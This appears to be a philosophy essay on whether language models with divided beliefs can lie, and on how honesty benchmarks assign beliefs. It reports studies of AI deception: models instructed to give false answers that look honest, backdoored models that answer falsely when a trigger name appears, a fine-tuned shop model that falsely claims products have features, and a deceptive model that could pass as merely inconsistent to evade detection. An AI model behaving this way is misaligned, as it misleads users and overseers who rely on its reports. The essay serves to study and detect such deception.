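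The researchers draw on Schwitzgebel's superficialism and attribute only a weak kind of belief to the models, limited to decisions like these. The model's choice of drug is fairly predictable, so the mismatch does not show that it is divided about which drug is better. If the model is divided, it is divided about what matters. A model that regularly names safety as its main reason while choosing by efficacy could fairly be said to only "kind of" believe that safety comes first, as Schwitzgebel says of himself and his family. The 11% of clear cases in which the stated reason was wrong are the best evidence for this division, and they would support the verdict more strongly if the same model made the same mistake every time.

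## Whether a model without a settled belief can lie

The gravity model that Slocum and colleagues trained uses an inverse cube law in its calculations, but calls the law false when it reviews a text. If a student asks the model how gravity weakens with distance and it states the inverse cube law, whether it lied depends on how we define lying. It also depends on whether the model has an in-between belief only that the law is true, or also that the law is false.

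### Two definitions

On the common definition, a speaker lies only if she believes that what she asserts is false. Some philosophers think it is enough that she doesn't believe what she asserts. Marsili, in *Lying and Insincerity*, cites Thomas Carson, Roy Sorensen and Don Fallis for this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds Seana Shiffrin, who holds that someone who is agnostic about a claim lies if they assert it without qualification.

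A man who has no idea whether the last train has left tells a stranger that it has. He is lying on the weaker definition, because he doesn't believe what he says, but not on the stronger one, because he doesn't believe it is false either.

Lying has other conditions too. The speaker must really be asserting something, not joking or acting, and many philosophers add that she must intend to deceive. If she clearly meets these conditions, only her belief is left to settle the matter. Where p is what she asserts:

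- On the stronger definition, she lied if and only if she believes not-p.
- On the weaker definition, she lied if and only if she doesn't believe p.

Suppose it is indeterminate whether she believes not-p. Under the stronger definition, if she definitely lied, she definitely believes not-p, and if she definitely didn't lie, she definitely doesn't believe not-p. Both contradict the supposition, so the vagueness of "believes" makes it indeterminate whether she lied. The same argument works for the weaker definition if we replace "believes not-p" with "doesn't believe p".

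Someone can be in between about p without being in between about not-p. When Schwitzgebel could recall his old phone number only with a prompt, he was in between about the claim that it was his number, but he plainly didn't believe that it was the wrong number. The gravity model is in between about both p and not-p.

| Profile | Stronger definition | Weaker definition |
|---|---|---|
| In between about p, but plainly doesn't believe not-p (the half-forgotten number) | Didn't lie | Indeterminate |
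| In between about p and about not-p (the gravity model) | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |

The definitions disagree about whether reciting the phone number would be a lie, and the stronger one gives the better answer. If Schwitzgebel had recited the number to a friend, we might have called him unreliable, but we wouldn't have wondered whether he was lying.

The weaker definition does even worse if we follow Schwitzgebel's option and reserve "believes" for clear cases. Juliet, the professor who argues for equality but grades with bias, then believes neither that the races are equally intelligent nor that they are not. Under the weaker definition, she lies every time she defends equality, while under the stronger one, a divided speaker can never lie about the subject that divides her. Neither result is attractive, which is a reason to leave "believes" vague.

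Benton (2018) suggests in *Lying, Accuracy, and Credence* that a speaker is merely insincere if she asserts what she doesn't believe, and lies if she asserts what she believes to be false. Schwitzgebel's recital of the number would then be a borderline case of insincerity and plainly not a lie. The small model that answered YES when it had no belief about where an ant had ended up was plainly insincere, if it was asserting anything, but it didn't lie either.

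### Lying by degrees

Philosophers who write about lying usually assume that a speaker believes either that her statement is true or that it is false. Marsili (2014), in *Lying as a scalar phenomenon*, argues that this assumption leaves out ordinary uncertainty. In one example, Erwin asks Niels whether Erwin's cat is dead, and Niels says no, although he is 60% confident that it is. If lying requires believing that one's statement is false, Niels may not have lied, because 60% confidence may be too little for belief.

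The weaker definition does count his answer as a lie, but it is too broad. A speaker who thinks her statement is probably true, without quite believing it, would also be lying. So would a politician who doesn't know what "LGBT" stands for and tells a journalist that LGBT rights are of central importance to his party. Many philosophers follow Harry Frankfurt in calling talk like the politician's bullshit rather than lying, because the speaker hasn't considered whether it is true.

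Carson also considers a middle position, that a speaker lies only if she believes her statement is at least probably false. If "probably" means a confidence of about 75%, Niels is still not a liar, and the threshold seems arbitrary. Marsili proposes that the speaker must be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. Under this condition, Niels is a liar and the politician is not. Marsili doesn't treat 50% as a sharp boundary, since nobody can feel the difference between a confidence of 0.49 and 0.51. The more confident the speaker is that her statement is false, the clearer it is that she is lying.

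Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, argues that lying is wrong because the liar expects anyone who trusts her to end up with less accurate beliefs, and so to be less likely to get what they want. The harm is of the same kind whether or not the liar's confidence reaches the level of belief. Krauss compares the usual definition, which requires the speaker to believe that what she says is false, to a law that counts taking $100 as theft but not taking $40. He replaces this condition with a "worse-off requirement", under which a speaker lies only if she expects her listener's degree of belief to become less accurate if the listener trusts her.

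Krauss doesn't choose a measure of inaccuracy, but a common one is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if p is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the speaker's credence in p is c and the listener's is x. The speaker then expects the listener's inaccuracy to be:

c(1 − x)² + (1 − c)x² = (x − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term doesn't depend on the listener. So if the listener moves from x₀ to x₁, the damage the speaker expects is:

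expected damage = (x₁ − c)² − (x₀ − c)²

In Krauss's main example, the speaker's credence is 0.51, and she expects her assertion to raise the listener's from 0.5 to 0.8. The expected damage is 0.29² − 0.01², or 0.084. This is above zero, so the speaker meets the requirement even though she thinks her statement is slightly more likely to be true than false.

Benton answers with two cases. In the first, a speaker who is certain of p tells someone who is certain of not-p that p is false. The listener's credence can't get any worse, so the expected damage is zero, yet the speaker is plainly lying. In the second, two people both have a credence of 0.8 in p, and one tells the other that p is true, expecting to raise the listener's credence a little. Any move away from 0.8 counts as damage when measured against the speaker's own credence, although she is saying what she takes to be true.

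In *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, Marsili concludes that Krauss has described what is wrong with deceiving people, which is only part of what is wrong with most lies. Marsili holds that all lies break a norm of sincerity, and that they break it more severely the more confident the speaker is that her statement is false. The speaker at 0.51 is a borderline case, and intuitions about her are weak.

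### One model, three credences

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Sydney model's behavior varies consistently with the task. When a user asks directly about Australia's capital, it behaves like someone with a credence of 0.9 that the capital is Sydney. When it plans trips, it behaves like someone with a credence of 0.1, so the average is 0.5. It now tells a user that Sydney is the capital, and the user's credence rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

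| Credence that Sydney is the capital | Marsili's condition | Krauss's expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (direct questions) | Sincere | 0.01 − 0.16 = −0.15 |
| 0.5 (the average) | Borderline | 0.09 − 0 = 0.09 |
| 0.1 (trip planning) | Insincere | 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 |

The same sentence is an honest answer, a borderline case or a clear lie, depending on which credence we use. The average, 0.5, describes the model worst, as it did Geraldine, because something with that credence would say it wasn't sure. To choose 0.9 or 0.1 instead, we would have to decide whether the model's answers or its plans show what it believes, which we can't settle.

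Rowbottom would use the credence the model has in the context where it speaks, so he could say that the model answered sincerely. That works if the model's credences divide by context as neatly as they do here. If the model sometimes contradicts itself within one conversation, it may not have a single credence in that context either. The accounts of Marsili and Krauss work best for models like the strongest ones Smolin and Wilder tested, whose responses to many prompts fit a single degree of belief.

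Marsili also describes lies about matters of degree. Mickey tells Daisy that Donald is not bald, although he thinks that Donald nearly is. Mickey may be quite sure how much hair Donald has and still think the statement is only partly true. Niels is different, because a cat is either dead or alive and he is unsure which. The divided model differs from both. It is simply false that Sydney is the capital, and the model shows no hesitation, but it has the belief only to a degree.

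Marsili's idea that some lies are clearer than others can still apply to such a model. The more of its dispositions fit the belief that Sydney is not the capital, the clearer it is that the model lied. But we can no longer measure this on a single scale, because we would have to say which dispositions fit and how much each matters.

### Whether only conscious beliefs count

The derivation above implies that it is indeterminate whether Juliet lies when she says that the races are equally intelligent. Most people would say that she plainly doesn't, because she has studied the question, reached a conclusion and reported it.

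Andreas Stokke's account of insincerity gives the intuitive answer. According to a review of his book *Lying and Insincerity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls the account "shallow" because insincerity depends on the speaker's conscious beliefs. Someone who consciously believes not-p and asserts p is insincere, even if her unconscious beliefs give p some support. Stokke's reason is that we can hold people responsible for the motives and beliefs they are aware of. By this standard, Juliet is sincere because she consciously judges that the races are equal.

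This blocks the first step of the derivation. If lying depends only on what a speaker consciously believes, it can be clear that Juliet isn't lying even when it isn't clear what she believes. But sincerity then becomes a less useful guide to what a person will do. Juliet's students learn from her sincere words which side she will take in a debate, but not how she will mark their essays.

Unnsteinsson, in *How to Express Implicit Attitudes*, argues that unconscious states can also determine whether an utterance is sincere. In his example, the speaker firmly believes that his friend Peg should have a golden bathtub, but would be ashamed to admit it, even to himself. He says "A golden bathtub would be nice" and thinks he is only making a suggestion. Unnsteinsson thinks the speaker has actually asserted the belief he won't acknowledge. If so, whether the speaker was sincere depends on that hidden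 belief.

This is a plausible description of the bathtub remark, because the hidden belief explains why the speaker made it. It is harder to apply to Juliet, whose statements about equality come from her considered view of the research, while her racist expectations show up elsewhere. So even if unconscious beliefs sometimes count toward whether a statement is a lie, it matters whether they helped produce the statement.

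Other tests of sincerity also fail as general rules. In *The Trouble with Being Sincere*, Chan and Kahane (2011) say that the dominant view used to be that an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker doesn't believe it. The weaker definition of lying uses the same condition. They argue that this view and four alternatives all face persuasive counterexamples. The alternatives define an insincere speaker, respectively, as one who asserts p but doesn't express a belief that p, doesn't believe that she believes p, doesn't assent to p, or doesn't express any of these states.

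The alternatives give different results for Juliet. Whether she expresses a belief in equality is as unclear as whether she has one. If she learns about her own bias and begins to doubt that she fully believes in equality, the second alternative counts her as insincere just when she has become more honest with herself. The other two count her as sincere, because she assents to what she says and expresses that assent. So the tests that clearly count her as sincere are based on assent, as Stokke's is based on conscious belief.

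These accounts are hard to apply to a language model because nobody knows whether models are conscious. Marsili's degrees of confidence are also conscious ones, so we can't simply put a probe reading of 0.17 into his condition. The nearest substitute for a conscious state may be the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the Sydney model wrote that the capital is Canberra and then told the user it was Sydney, the model would resemble someone who consciously believes one thing and says another. If its reasoning never mentioned Canberra, the low reading would be more like an unconscious state, and by Stokke's standard it wouldn't make the answer insincere.

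Written reasoning is an imperfect substitute, though. When Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted its own reasoning about 3 + 5, that looked more like a slip than a lie.

### How a benchmark decides what a model believes

Researchers who measure how often models lie need a belief to compare each answer with. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intention that the listener accept it. They wrote scenarios, such as grant proposals and press statements, in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, instead of testing for the intention separately.

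Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a question with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has four steps.

1. A "pressure prompt" puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to state something false about the proposition.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details.
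3. A second language model reads the replies and records what each one implies about the proposition. Vague replies, such as "some people say", count as taking no position.
4. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief. A pressured statement that contradicts this belief is a lie.

In Schwitzgebel's terms, the benchmark treats pressure as an excusing condition, like the stinginess that leads Joe to deny having beer. A model that gives one answer under pressure and another in every neutral conversation keeps a settled belief and lies about it. This reasoning holds only if the prompt doesn't change the belief, so the researchers left out prompts that offered new evidence.

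After each pressured answer, GPT-4o was asked a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, and its reply about whether it had lied agreed with the benchmark's label 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the contradictions are real, but weaker evidence about belief, because a neutral answer and an admission of lying are both things the model says when asked.

When the neutral answers conflict, or the model doesn't know the answer, the researchers record "no belief" and don't count the statement as a lie. They reason that a model with no belief about a question can't lie about it by the standard definition. Larger models passed the consistency checks more often, which the researchers take as support for treating beliefs as something we can study in language models.

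Under the rule for missing beliefs, every "no belief" verdict raises a model's honesty score, because the benchmark calculates that score as 100% minus the share of lies. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama model in the test, was explicitly honest in 13.9% of cases and lied in 13.1%, so it scored 86.9%. In the other 73% of cases, it evaded the question, refused to answer or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was honest far more often, in 47.6% of cases, but scored only 73.4% because it lied in 26.6%. These models date from early 2025 or before, but the rule would have the same effect on any model that often fails the belief checks.

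Ren and colleagues saw the problem and repeated their comparison of small and large models without the cases where a model had no belief. Larger models still tended to be less honest on the main measure, but the link between size and dishonesty was weaker. It disappeared on a stricter measure, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts.

Leaving out these cases makes sense when we compare models, but "no belief" is too strong a description of some of them. A model that contradicts itself may know nothing about the subject, like the one that lost track of the ant, or it may be divided, like the gravity model. On the stronger definition, the first plainly doesn't lie, but it is indeterminate whether the second does. A benchmark could distinguish the two by checking whether the neutral answers change at random, which suggests ignorance, or depend in a stable way on the kind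 of question, which suggests division.

The checks can also miss divided beliefs. Ren and colleagues explain belief by saying that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will use this fact when it gives directions to the capital, but their checks consist of a few questions. The divided Sydney model might say "Sydney" five times out of five and still book hotels in Canberra. The benchmark would then credit it with a settled belief that Sydney is the capital and label any statement to that effect honest. The rise in consistency with scale therefore shows that larger models give steadier answers, but not that their other behavior agrees with those answers.

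### Crediting a model with both answers

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader standard. It counts a model as believing a claim if the context contains clear evidence for the claim, if the model states the claim once the researchers remove an incentive to deny it, or if the model did well in training that required it to internalise the claim.

Because any one criterion for belief is enough, a model can meet one for p and another for not-p. Suppose the model that learned from invented documents that cakes bake best at 450°F looks up a recipe that clearly gives 350°F as the best temperature. Its training counts as grounds for one belief and the recipe as grounds for the other. The paper defines a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, so the model tells one whichever temperature it recommends.

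Gertler's two-belief view of Juliet leads to the same difficulty. On the stronger definition, she lies whichever belief she asserts. On the weaker definition, she lies in neither case, because she believes whichever one she asserts. The weaker definition usually counts more statements as lies, but here it counts fewer.

Hollinsworth and colleagues guard against one such clash by not inferring a belief from neutral questioning if something else, such as training, gives the model a competing incentive. They could extend this safeguard to all three criteria and credit a model with a belief only when no criterion supports the opposite claim. The cake model would then have no label until someone tested which temperature it uses in other tasks.

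## Judging honesty when belief is unsettled

Suppose the cake model still gives mixed results after further tests, recommending 450°F in recipes but setting a smart oven to 350°F. There may then be no clear answer to whether it lied to someone who asked how hot the oven should be. But that person can still judge whether to trust its next recipe, and the developer can still work out what to fix, without first settling what the model believes.

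### Describing the profile

Schwitzgebel advises describing how divided people behave in different circumstances instead of giving a yes or no, and he applies this to honesty as well as belief. Villia, an example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, is scrupulously honest except about her dating life. A friend lending her money can simply call her honest, but a friend introducing her to his brother should mention the exception.

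A report on a model could treat a single claim this way by recording when the model asserts it, whether the model defends it, and what the model does when a task depends on it. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly tested whether their models defended false claims and reasoned from them. A report on the Sydney model might look like this, with invented figures.

| Situation | What the model did in 20 trials |
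|---|---|
| A user asks for the capital of Australia | Said "Sydney" 18 times |
| A user doubts the answer "Sydney" | Defended it 7 times |
| A user wants a hotel near the parliament | Booked in Canberra 19 times |
| The same request, but the model's instructions reward bookings in Sydney | Booked in Canberra 18 times |

The last row matters most for honesty. The error appears only when someone asks the model directly, which looks more like a bad habit than deception. If the model had moved its bookings to Sydney when its instructions rewarded that, we would suspect it of hiding what it knew.

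A report can also include how stable a belief is. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. They pair a statement P that the probe classes as true with every other statement x that it doesn't class as false, in the form "Given x, P". The stability of the belief in P is the share of these pairings in which P's score stays above a threshold. If "Oslo is in Norway" stays above the threshold in 45 of 50 pairings, its stability is 0.9.

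Across 12 models, beliefs about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, while for beliefs about what medicines treat the figure was 0.71. The probe's score for a statement on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. When Dies and colleagues had a user repeatedly challenge beliefs with similar scores, the less stable ones moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A developer could use the measure to choose which claims to test more fully, though it doesn't show why a belief changes.

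One objection to a profile report is that it doesn't assess the model's honesty. A student who repeated the model's answer in an exam wants to know whether the model wronged her, and she can't learn that from a table of results. Schwitzgebel can say that once we have the table there is nothing more to learn about the model's belief, but we also judge whether particular statements are honest. He leaves open what sincerity requires, though he mentions the possibility that some cluster of dispositions is enough for sincerity but not for belief. If so, a profile report could show that a model was sincere even though its belief was unsettled, but we would first have to say which dispositions are enough.

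We may also not need a full report. Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula on two subject areas and used it to predict decisions in the third. The predictions remained highly accurate for the strongest models, so a user could have learned most of what she needed to know from a single degree of belief. A profile report is useful when that number predicts decisions poorly.

### What a flat answer claims

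We can often judge whether a speaker claimed too much without knowing what she believes. Some philosophers hold that a speaker should assert only what she believes (a belief norm), and others that she should assert only what she has good grounds for (a justification norm). If it is indeterminate whether a divided speaker believes p, it is also indeterminate whether she breaks the belief norm by asserting p. It can still be clear whether she meets the justification norm, because that depends on her grounds.

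*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman who has seen the inspection results for a glass skywalk and crossed it safely many times, but still steps back and expects the glass to give way. She has good grounds for saying the skywalk is safe, just as Juliet has good grounds for saying the races are equally intelligent. Juliet therefore isn't claiming too much when she says so flatly, but she would be if she added that she treats all her students accordingly.

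The Sydney model has worse grounds for its answer. Something in its training may support "Sydney", but something else in the model leads it to book hotels in Canberra. The philosopher Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment that the speaker needs to be entitled to make. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) applies this idea to language models and stresses the harm to readers, who will treat an overconfident claim as a safe premise. For example, a pupil who reads that Sydney is the capital may go on to write that the parliament meets there.

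If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital but uses Canberra when it plans trips, disclosing that conflict and suggesting that the user check would be more accurate than hedging. Hedging is the usual remedy for claiming too much, but "probably Sydney" would misdescribe a model that isn't unsure either when it answers or when it plans.

Zheng and colleagues also told 12 language models that a woman called Robin has evidence for p but believes not-p, and asked how likely she was to say various things. Almost every model predicted that she might flatly assert not-p. Predictions from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief norm better than the justification norm, while those from the K2 models fitted both equally well when the models reasoned first. These predictions were about Robin, so they are only weak evidence of how models themselves speak. If models do speak as they predict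 Robin would, contrary evidence alone won't make them qualify a flat answer.

Models can also present an answer more firmly than their own assessment of it warrants. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how likely each of their answers was to be correct and how firmly they could defend it. In one set of tests, they told Qwen3-32B to give a false answer that looked honest. It rated its deceptive answers at 0.07 for being correct and 0.44 for how firmly it could defend them. When they also told it to report the highest confidence it could justify, its rating for defending the answers rose to 0.85, while its rating for being correct fell to 0.05.

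The gap also appeared without instructions to lie. In scenarios with conflicting incentives, Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7-Flash rated their deceptive answers, but not their other answers, higher for defensibility than for truth. When readers compared two deceptive answers to the same prompt, they said in 78% of cases that they would sooner follow the one rated more defensible. The ratings are still only self-reports, and a model that answers one way and acts another might sincerely rate its answer as likely to be true.

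Judging a statement by its grounds does not show whether the speaker is honest. A witness who is certain about a face she barely saw claims too much without being dishonest, and someone can lie by asserting a well-supported claim that he privately rejects. Asking speakers to disclose conflicts does test honesty, since a speaker who knows about a conflict and denies it is hiding something. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) includes a simple test of this kind. After the model answers, the researchers ask it whether it said anything inaccurate or left out key facts, and another model classifies the reply as a confession, a refusal to confess or neither.

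A divided model might fail such a test because it doesn't know that it is divided. To disclose the conflict over Sydney, it would have to predict what it does when it plans trips. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models are bad at predicting their own behaviour from a description of a situation. The correlation between what models said they would do and what they did was only 0.04 when researchers asked directly, and 0.22 when a model had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour. Asking about AI assistants in general gave 0.16, so much of the models' limited success may not have come from knowledge about themselves. Models also understated their harmful behaviour. These tests weren't about factual beliefs, but they make it hard to treat silence about a conflict as concealment without evidence that the model could have reported it.

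### Indifference to the truth

Some people make false statements without caring whether they are true. *On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005) argues that this indifference is the essence of bullshit. It discusses a woman who feels ill and says she feels like a dog that has been run over, though she has no idea how such a dog feels. Her remark doesn't rest on a belief that it is true, or on a belief that it is false, as a lie would. *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) calls this attitude alethic indifference, from the Greek word for truth.

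Juliet isn't indifferent to the truth, because she studied the research to find out the answer. A divided speaker like her may seem to fit the description, since it isn't quite right to say that she believes what she asserts or that she believes the opposite. But her belief is unsettled because her responses to the question conflict, while the woman who mentions the dog isn't responding to any question about how dogs feel. The New Republic's *On Bullshit*, a review of the book, also points out that Frankfurt's speaker has to mask his indifference, which makes him a kind of liar about himself. Juliet doesn't have to fake a concern for the truth, because she has one.

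Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference in language models. They take the probability that a model gives a statement in a multiple-choice question as its belief, and compare it with whether the model claims the statement is true when it talks to a user. If r is the correlation between the two across many statements, then:

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, because a consistent liar still takes the truth into account. An index of 1 means the claims and beliefs have no linear relationship.

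This works for liars but not for every divided model. In the invented example below, one model is sincere, one always says the opposite of what it believes, and one does this about gravity but is sincere about geography.

| Statement | Belief | Sincere model | Lying model | Divided model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 0.9 | True | False | True |
| Paris is in Spain | 0.1 | False | True | False |
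| Gravity follows an inverse square law | 0.9 | True | False | False |
| Gravity follows an inverse cube law | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| **Bullshit Index** | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The divided model gets the highest possible score, although someone who knew the subject and the model's belief could predict every claim it made. Calculating the index separately for each of the two subjects would give 0. A model whose claims did not depend on its information would still score high when scored that way.

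Liang and colleagues found claims of that sort in a simulated shop. They tested Llama-3-8B before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, in this case of their immediate satisfaction. When the model had information that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, it claimed the feature was there 12% of the time before this training and 68% afterwards. When it had no information, the share rose from 21% to 85%. Its multiple-choice answers suggested that it hadn't become much more confused about the products. "Bullshit" is a fair word for this, because the model said much the same thing whatever the facts were. The models are small and old now, but the incentive to please customers is still there.

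*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal system that counts a statement as honest if the speaker's list of beliefs supports it and as dishonest if not. The system treats anything the list doesn't support as something the speaker takes to be false. It therefore can't represent a speaker who believes neither p nor not-p, which Icard and colleagues give as the reason it can't express bullshit.

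It can't represent divided belief either. If we left both "Sydney" and "Canberra" off the Sydney model's list, either answer would be dishonest, and if we added one of them, that answer would be plainly honest. A third value for "neither" would cover the bullshitter, but Juliet would get the same value. To tell them apart, we have to change the evidence and see whether the speaker's answer changes with it.

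*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues more generally that a system is bullshitting if the reward it trains on is indifferent to truth, whether or not the system has intentions of its own. But a model can learn to use information about what is true even when its training doesn't reward truth as such, because the information helps it predict text or please people who check its answers. And if the reward alone made an answer bullshit, a model's correct answers would be bullshit too. This is consistent with Frankfurt's view that bullshit can be true, but the label would no longer help us decide which answers to distrust. The argument is more useful as a criticism of the people who chose the reward.

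### Dividing praise and blame

Zimmerman thinks that a person doesn't have a false belief if the normal responses to a false belief would be out of place. Schwitzgebel replies that our responses to divided people are mixed. The mix can differ from person to person. For example, a friend might interrupt one of Juliet's biased reactions by giving her an argument for equality at the right moment, and Kaipeng's fellow Stoics might scorn his wavering attitude to death.

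Our responses to a model can split in the same way. We can reasonably correct the Sydney model when it answers a direct question and rely on it when it books a hotel. A user could praise its bookings and complain about its answers without contradicting himself.

But Juliet is one person, responsible for all her reactions. Schwitzgebel says that it takes work to bring our habits into line with our judgements, and that others rightly rebuke us if we don't do it. A rebuke can lead Juliet to read the next essay more carefully. A model that keeps no memory between conversations can't work on its habits this way, so complaining to it achieves little beyond the conversation, though its developer can retrain it. Criticism of the model therefore mainly describes its faults, and blame should go to the people who could have corrected them.

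This makes some cases easier to judge. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely whenever the user's message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers as 84% and 87% likely to be correct, but they answered correctly when the trigger was missing. It is hard to say whether they believed the false answers. If a company installed such a trigger in a product, we could blame the company without knowing whether the model believed its answers.

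Dividing the blame can also leave everyone with too little of it. The developer might blame the training data, the shop that uses the model might blame the developer, and both might blame the model. But a developer who knew about the fault and a shop that ignored complaints about it can both be fully to blame, because one's blame need not reduce the other's.

### Excuses and accusations

A developer could still try to use the in-between verdict as an excuse, arguing that the model had no settled belief, so it didn't lie, so nobody did anything wrong. The last step doesn't follow, but it is easy to take without noticing. Scoring on the MASK benchmark involves a similar step when a missing belief raises a model's honesty score.

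Schwitzgebel wanted the verdict to have the opposite effect. When he says that he only "kind of" believes that his family matters more than his work, he is admitting a fault. Likewise, calling a model in between about a fact means that its answers and its conduct don't agree, so a developer who accepts this verdict also accepts that the model needs work.

A deceptive model is a harder case, because it might look divided if it told the truth often enough, and a verdict of in-between belief would then clear it of lying. The best way to detect this is to vary the model's incentives, as in the last row of the profile report. If the false answers appear only when they serve some purpose, the model's belief is settled and it is lying. But testers can't try every incentive, and they may miss the one that leads the model to lie.

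If we force a verdict by picking one of a chatbot's two contradictory statements as its true belief, we treat the other as a lie, even though, as Smith and colleagues noted, we may have no evidence for the choice. Smolin and Wilder raise the case of a model that gives an event a 60% chance but refuses a bet on it at two to one, which would be a good bet at that probability. The model may have a single degree of belief and, like the weaker models in their study, just require more confidence before it bets. In that case, it would be wrong to accuse it of lying about the 60%.

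Asad and colleagues guard against such accusations by requiring evidence of an attempt to mislead. Their monitor, a second language model that reads the reasoning and the answer, doesn't label a response deceptive if it is an ordinary error or if there isn't enough evidence. This protects unstable models but misses some deceptive ones.

Mistaking an unstable model for a lying one, or the reverse, leads to the wrong repair. If the model is unstable, the developer may look for a motive when a few worked examples in the prompt would have fixed its answers. If it is lying, he may train it to be more consistent and end up with a model that lies more consistently. The second mistake is much more dangerous when the model controls something important. In that case, the developer can limit what the model is allowed to do while he investigates, without first deciding that it lied.
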